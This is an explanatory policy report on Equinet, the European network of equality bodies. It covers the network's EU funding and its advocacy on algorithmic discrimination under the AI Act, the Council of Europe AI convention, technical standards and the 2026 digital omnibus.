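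Under the same draft, grants would normally take the form of either funding "not linked to costs" or simplified payments such as lump sums. Actual costs would be repaid only where a project could not otherwise reach its aims. In a year like 2020, Equinet's grant would then not automatically fall in line with its travel spending. Equinet might instead have to show that it had delivered what it promised, which could be just as difficult with half its events cancelled.

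The size of the programme is still in dispute. In June 2026 Parliament rejected the member states' first draft of the long-term budget (Euronews, *EU Parliament rejects member states’ first draft of long-term budget*, 2026). On 19 November two parliamentary committees backed €10.72 billion for AgoraEU, against the Commission's €8.58 billion (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for €10.72bn cultural and journalism fund despite budget clash*, 2026). *AgoraEU 2028-2034* (2026), from the campaign group Alliance4Europe, put the Council's figure at €6 billion and urged EU leaders to close the gap at a special summit on 26 and 27 November.

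Seven years at the level of Equinet's 2020 budget would cost about €8.4 million, or 0.14% of the lowest figure, €6 billion. A smaller programme would mean more competition for equality money, but the clause that names Equinet and the amount the Commission then chooses to award matter more to the network than the programme's total.

Delay may be the more immediate risk, since the EU was late with the last two programmes. This time Equinet has some protection. The Commission's 2025 work programme provided for Equinet's grant for 2026 and for a partnership agreement covering 2026 to 2028. If the Commission keeps funding Equinet a year ahead, CERV's last budget, for 2027, will pay for the network's work in 2028, and Equinet will not need AgoraEU money until 2029.

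## How did AI come onto Equinet's agenda?

Feryn's director said publicly that the firm would not hire immigrants, so Belgium's equality body knew whom to sue and for what. Nobody makes such an announcement when software ranks job applicants or selects benefit claimants for a fraud check. A rejected applicant sees one rejection and cannot compare it with thousands of others. Even software that uses no data on ethnicity or sex can discriminate by proxy, through neutral-looking data that track a protected characteristic, as Xenidis explains in *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (2025), a report for the Council of Europe. A postcode, for example, may track ethnic origin. Equality bodies rely heavily on complaints, and people don't complain about treatment they cannot see.

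The Dutch childcare benefits affair is the best-known case. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring system to decide which parents' claims to check, and it wrongly treated thousands of parents, many from migrant families, as fraudsters. Xenidis notes how hard it was for those parents to find out why the system had flagged them. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Equinet's Dutch member, examined the tax authority's figures and reported in 2022 that the authority had checked parents of foreign origin more often. The institute considered this enough to presume discrimination, so in individual cases the tax authority would have to prove that it had not discriminated. This helps people who cannot inspect the system that flagged them. The institute then ruled on parents' complaints, but journalists, lawyers and members of parliament had exposed the affair before its 2022 report.

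### The 2018 decision and the 2020 report

Equinet took up AI before the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. In 2018 its Board noted that no European study had examined the benefits and risks of AI for equality from the viewpoint of equality bodies, and it committed the network to producing one. Two British barristers, Robin Allen and Dee Masters, wrote the resulting report, *Regulating for an Equal AI*, which Equinet published in 2020.

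*Regulating AI*, by Allen and Masters, examined how organisations used AI and simpler automated decision-making, what Equinet's members were doing about it, and how far existing equality law could deal with the problems. It also gave practical guidance on identifying a system's effects on equality and included a tool for checking whether an AI product complied with existing law. Allen and Masters thought the main limit on equality bodies was a practical one, because the bodies needed governments to give them adequate powers and secure funding. They also wanted the bodies to join the expert groups drafting AI strategies and laws, and to be the first place others turned to for advice on AI and discrimination.

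The report recommended more power and money for equality bodies, which is unsurprising because Equinet, their own network, had commissioned it. It was a lobbying document from the start as well as a manual, since Equinet also encouraged its members to use it in the European Commission's consultation on AI, which was open at the time.

The first AI task force was part of Equinet's working group on communication. David Coulter, of Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, drafted the first version of Equinet's *Good Practice Guide* there, as a companion to the report. In 2021 Equinet ran an online training course on AI and opened a web platform with a discussion forum for members' staff. From 2022 Equinet had a separate group on AI, at first called a cluster, which became permanent in 2024. Valérie Fontaine of France's Defender of Rights moderated it at the end of 2024.

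The training became more practical over time, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Equality*, Equinet's summary of its AI work. At a "legal clinic" in 2022, participants worked through how an equality body might assess and litigate two real court cases. Another course that year covered how to find discrimination in systems whose workings are hidden. In 2023 members visited the Defender of Rights to learn how to use data protection law against discriminatory AI, with help from the French data protection authority.

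### What Equinet wanted from the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product safety law. Companies that develop AI systems, which the Act calls providers, would mostly assess their own products before selling them. National market surveillance authorities, which also deal with unsafe goods, would check the products afterwards. The strictest rules would apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, education, policing and social benefits.

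Equinet's *Regulating for European AI that Protects and Advances Equality*, a position paper by its policy officer Milla Vidina, objected to this model. The paper has a 2021 copyright mark, but Equinet dates it to 2022. Vidina argued that a product safety test misses much of the harm from discrimination, because that harm can be immaterial and fall on whole groups. The paper made eight demands, and the Act that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024 met some of them.

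| Equinet's demand | The AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Equality as a leading concern of the law | Largely met. Protecting fundamental rights is one of the Act's stated aims. |
| Complaints and redress for harm from any AI system | Partly met. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, and people affected by many high-risk systems can ask for an explanation. The Act gives no right to compensation. |
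| A definition of risk based on rights | Not met. The product safety model remained. |
| Equality impact assessments throughout a system's life, with outside participation | Partly met. Public bodies and some private users must assess high-risk systems before first use, but they do this themselves. |
| Enforceable equality duties for all developers and users | Not met. Providers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias. |
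| Risk levels set only after an impact assessment | Not met. The Act lists high-risk uses in advance. |
| A duty to consult equality bodies | Partly met. Market surveillance authorities must cooperate with them when they find a risk to fundamental rights. |
| Permanent, funded cooperation between regulators | Partly met. States must help the authorities coordinate, but the Act sets aside no money for equality bodies. |

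Equinet failed to change the law's basic design but gained some procedures. It is hard to say how many of those gains were due to Equinet, because Parliament and many campaign groups were asking for similar things. In July 2023, during the final negotiations, Equinet's *Ensuring European AI that Protects and Promotes Equality for All* (2023) mostly urged governments to accept Parliament's amendments, one of which would have let equality bodies require corrective action. Before the last round that December, Equinet and ENNHRI, the European network of national human rights institutions, issued a joint statement asking for effective cooperation between the Act's enforcers and existing equality and human rights bodies.

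Article 77 was the provision most useful to equality bodies, but Equinet can't take credit for it because the article's two main powers were already in the Commission's draft. Bodies that protect fundamental rights could request any documentation the Act requires for a high-risk system, if they needed it for their work. If the documents were not enough, they could ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. Vidina's paper had treated these powers as insufficient because they did not settle who would do what.

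Governments must also name the bodies that can use Article 77. Ireland, for example, named nine. An equality body left off its government's list has to rely on other laws.

### The Council of Europe and the technical standards

Equinet was also active in Strasbourg, where the Council of Europe was drafting a convention on AI and human rights. It had contributed to earlier consultations, and in January 2023 it became an observer on the drafting committee, which allowed it to comment and attend plenary sessions. Equinet and ENNHRI asked for independent and effective oversight in each country. On 14 March 2024, right after the committee presented the final text, Equinet, dissatisfied with the result, delivered a "statement of concern".

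Technical standards may matter more in practice. The AI Act sets general requirements, for example on data quality and human oversight, and leaves the details to standards that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law. The standards will also determine much of what companies write down, and therefore what an equality body finds when it obtains the documents.

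The drafting takes place in a committee, JTC 21, in which Equinet has liaison status. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024), a guide commissioned by Equinet, explains that manufacturers play the central role in such committees and that the EU does not pay civil society groups to attend. Mittelstadt calls Equinet "something of an outlier" because it has members across the EU and had funding for the work through an academic project.

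This was probably "Equality by design, deliberation and oversight", which ran from early 2024 to May 2025 and employed a legal officer, Fabian Lütz, at Equinet. The project was to produce online training for equality bodies and civil society on investigating AI systems. A separate strand put Britain's equality commission in touch with technology companies to find out how well the companies understood equality law. The project helped Equinet take part in setting standards, but Equinet's outline of it does not name the funder.

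### A manual for powers that soon changed

Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency paid for the guide by Brent Mittelstadt, a professor at Oxford. Equinet completed it in December 2024 and released it early the next year. Mittelstadt based the guide on the two powers in Article 77 of the Act. Companies mostly assess themselves under the Act, which he considers weaker than an outside check, so he thought it all the more important that equality bodies read the resulting documents and report problems.

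Part of this advice went out of date within two years. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package that would amend several digital laws and was presented as simplification. Half of it concerned the AI Act. Equinet and ENNHRI opposed several of the changes in a joint statement on 12 March 2026. The next day the Dutch institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, forwarded the statement to the Dutch Senate with its own comments, *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026), in time for a debate on the Dutch negotiating position.

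The two networks objected most directly to the change to Article 77, which would make equality bodies request documents through the market surveillance authority instead of from the company. They expected delays, filtered information and dependence on an authority that might lack staff or interest. They also saw a possible conflict with the standards directives, which require states to give equality bodies effective access to the information they need to establish discrimination. IHREC, Ireland's equality body, made a similar argument in its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment* and warned of "procedural gatekeeping".

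Parliament and the Council agreed on a text in May 2026, and it became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July. Under Article 77, equality bodies can no longer get documents directly from companies. They now have access to them "from the relevant market surveillance authority", which must obtain them from the company where necessary and "without undue delay". The preamble in the Council of the EU's version (2026) adds that equality bodies keep any power they have under other EU or national laws to question companies directly.

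How much an equality body loses therefore depends on its country. One with strong national investigative powers can still write to the company directly. Others should be able to use the standards directives, where governments have transposed them and left inquiries to the equality body. Going through the market surveillance authority may also suit a small equality body with no technical staff, since the authority can demand the documents on its behalf. Some requests will presumably have to go to the Commission's AI Office, which is the market surveillance authority for certain systems, including many that run on their provider's own general-purpose model.

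Equinet and ENNHRI did better on the public register of AI systems. Providers can decide that a system in a high-risk field is not high-risk, and the Commission wanted to stop requiring them to register such systems. The requirement survived, but a provider no longer has to publish the reasons for its decision or the countries where it sells the system, according to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups. An equality body can therefore learn from the register that a system exists, but not whether anyone uses it in its country.

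The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The two networks wanted to keep that date, but lawmakers postponed the rules to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. A government that already scores benefit claimants for fraud could therefore go years without having to produce most of the documents that Mittelstadt told equality bodies to request.

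Equinet was more supportive of the Commission's proposal on sensitive data than some of its allies suggested. The omnibus lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. The European Disability Forum opposed this, and its paper *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal and its proposed changes* (2026) cites Equinet and ENNHRI as having warned against it. Equinet and ENNHRI did warn that collecting such data could become normal, but they wrote that they "generally endorse" the expansion, provided that the existing safeguards remained. Equality bodies have a reason to support it, since it is hard to show that a system disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it. The final law allows such processing only where "strictly necessary" and applies the same safeguards to all organisations that do it.

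The omnibus also tested Equinet's independence from its main funder, the Commission, which wanted to loosen a law that the network was defending. The joint statement criticised the Commission for proposing the changes without an impact assessment or adequate consultation, and asked lawmakers to reject some of them. EDRi went further and called on Parliament to vote down the whole text. The difference may reflect Equinet's dependence on the Commission's grant, or simply the habits of a network of public bodies. Any effect of the criticism on the grant would show only in later awards.

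### Do equality bodies have the means?

A right to documents helps an equality body only if it knows which system to ask about. Xenidis found that public administrations often do not disclose which automated systems they use. In France, campaigners who asked about a system that gives families on benefits a fraud-risk score received the code of old versions and a partly blacked-out list of variables. Finland is more open because its authorities must publish information about automated decision-making on their websites.

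Some systems may also fall outside the AI Act. Shrishak and Pénicaud (2025), in *European policy guidelines on AI and algorithm-driven discrimination*, expect some organisations to argue that their automated systems are not AI. They advise equality bodies to read the definition of AI broadly.

The work requires skills that are unusual for lawyers, and training would not resolve some of the difficulties. Mittelstadt points out that the law is unclear about how large a statistical difference between groups must be to count as discrimination. Data for measuring bias are often missing. An algorithm can also disadvantage a group that no equality law protects, because it sorts people by combinations of characteristics that have no name. Market surveillance authorities know how to test products, but EDF notes that they do not specialise in discrimination, so they and equality bodies need each other's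 expertise.

Lack of funding is a common complaint. At a European workshop in May 2025, Vidina said regulators had too little funding, and the human rights barrister Louise Hooper called for stronger powers, according to Digital Watch's *Workshop 1*. The standards directives let each government decide how much funding to provide.

These assessments come from people close to the equality bodies. Equinet published Mittelstadt's guide, three of its members, from Belgium, Finland and Portugal, collaborated on the two Council of Europe reports, and Vidina commented on a draft of the guidelines. Their accounts of the legal obstacles are specific enough to check, but a claim that equality bodies need more money would be more convincing from an auditor who had compared their budgets with their caseloads.

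Equinet's own AI staff is small. Vidina was the contact for the 2020 report, wrote the position paper, edited Mittelstadt's guide and was still leading Equinet's AI work in 2025. At the end of 2024 the only other employee listed for AI was Lütz, whose project ended the following May. Equinet may have hired since, because the Commission's larger grant from 2025 was partly for AI. But much of its AI expertise has depended on Vidina and on the time its members' staff can spare.
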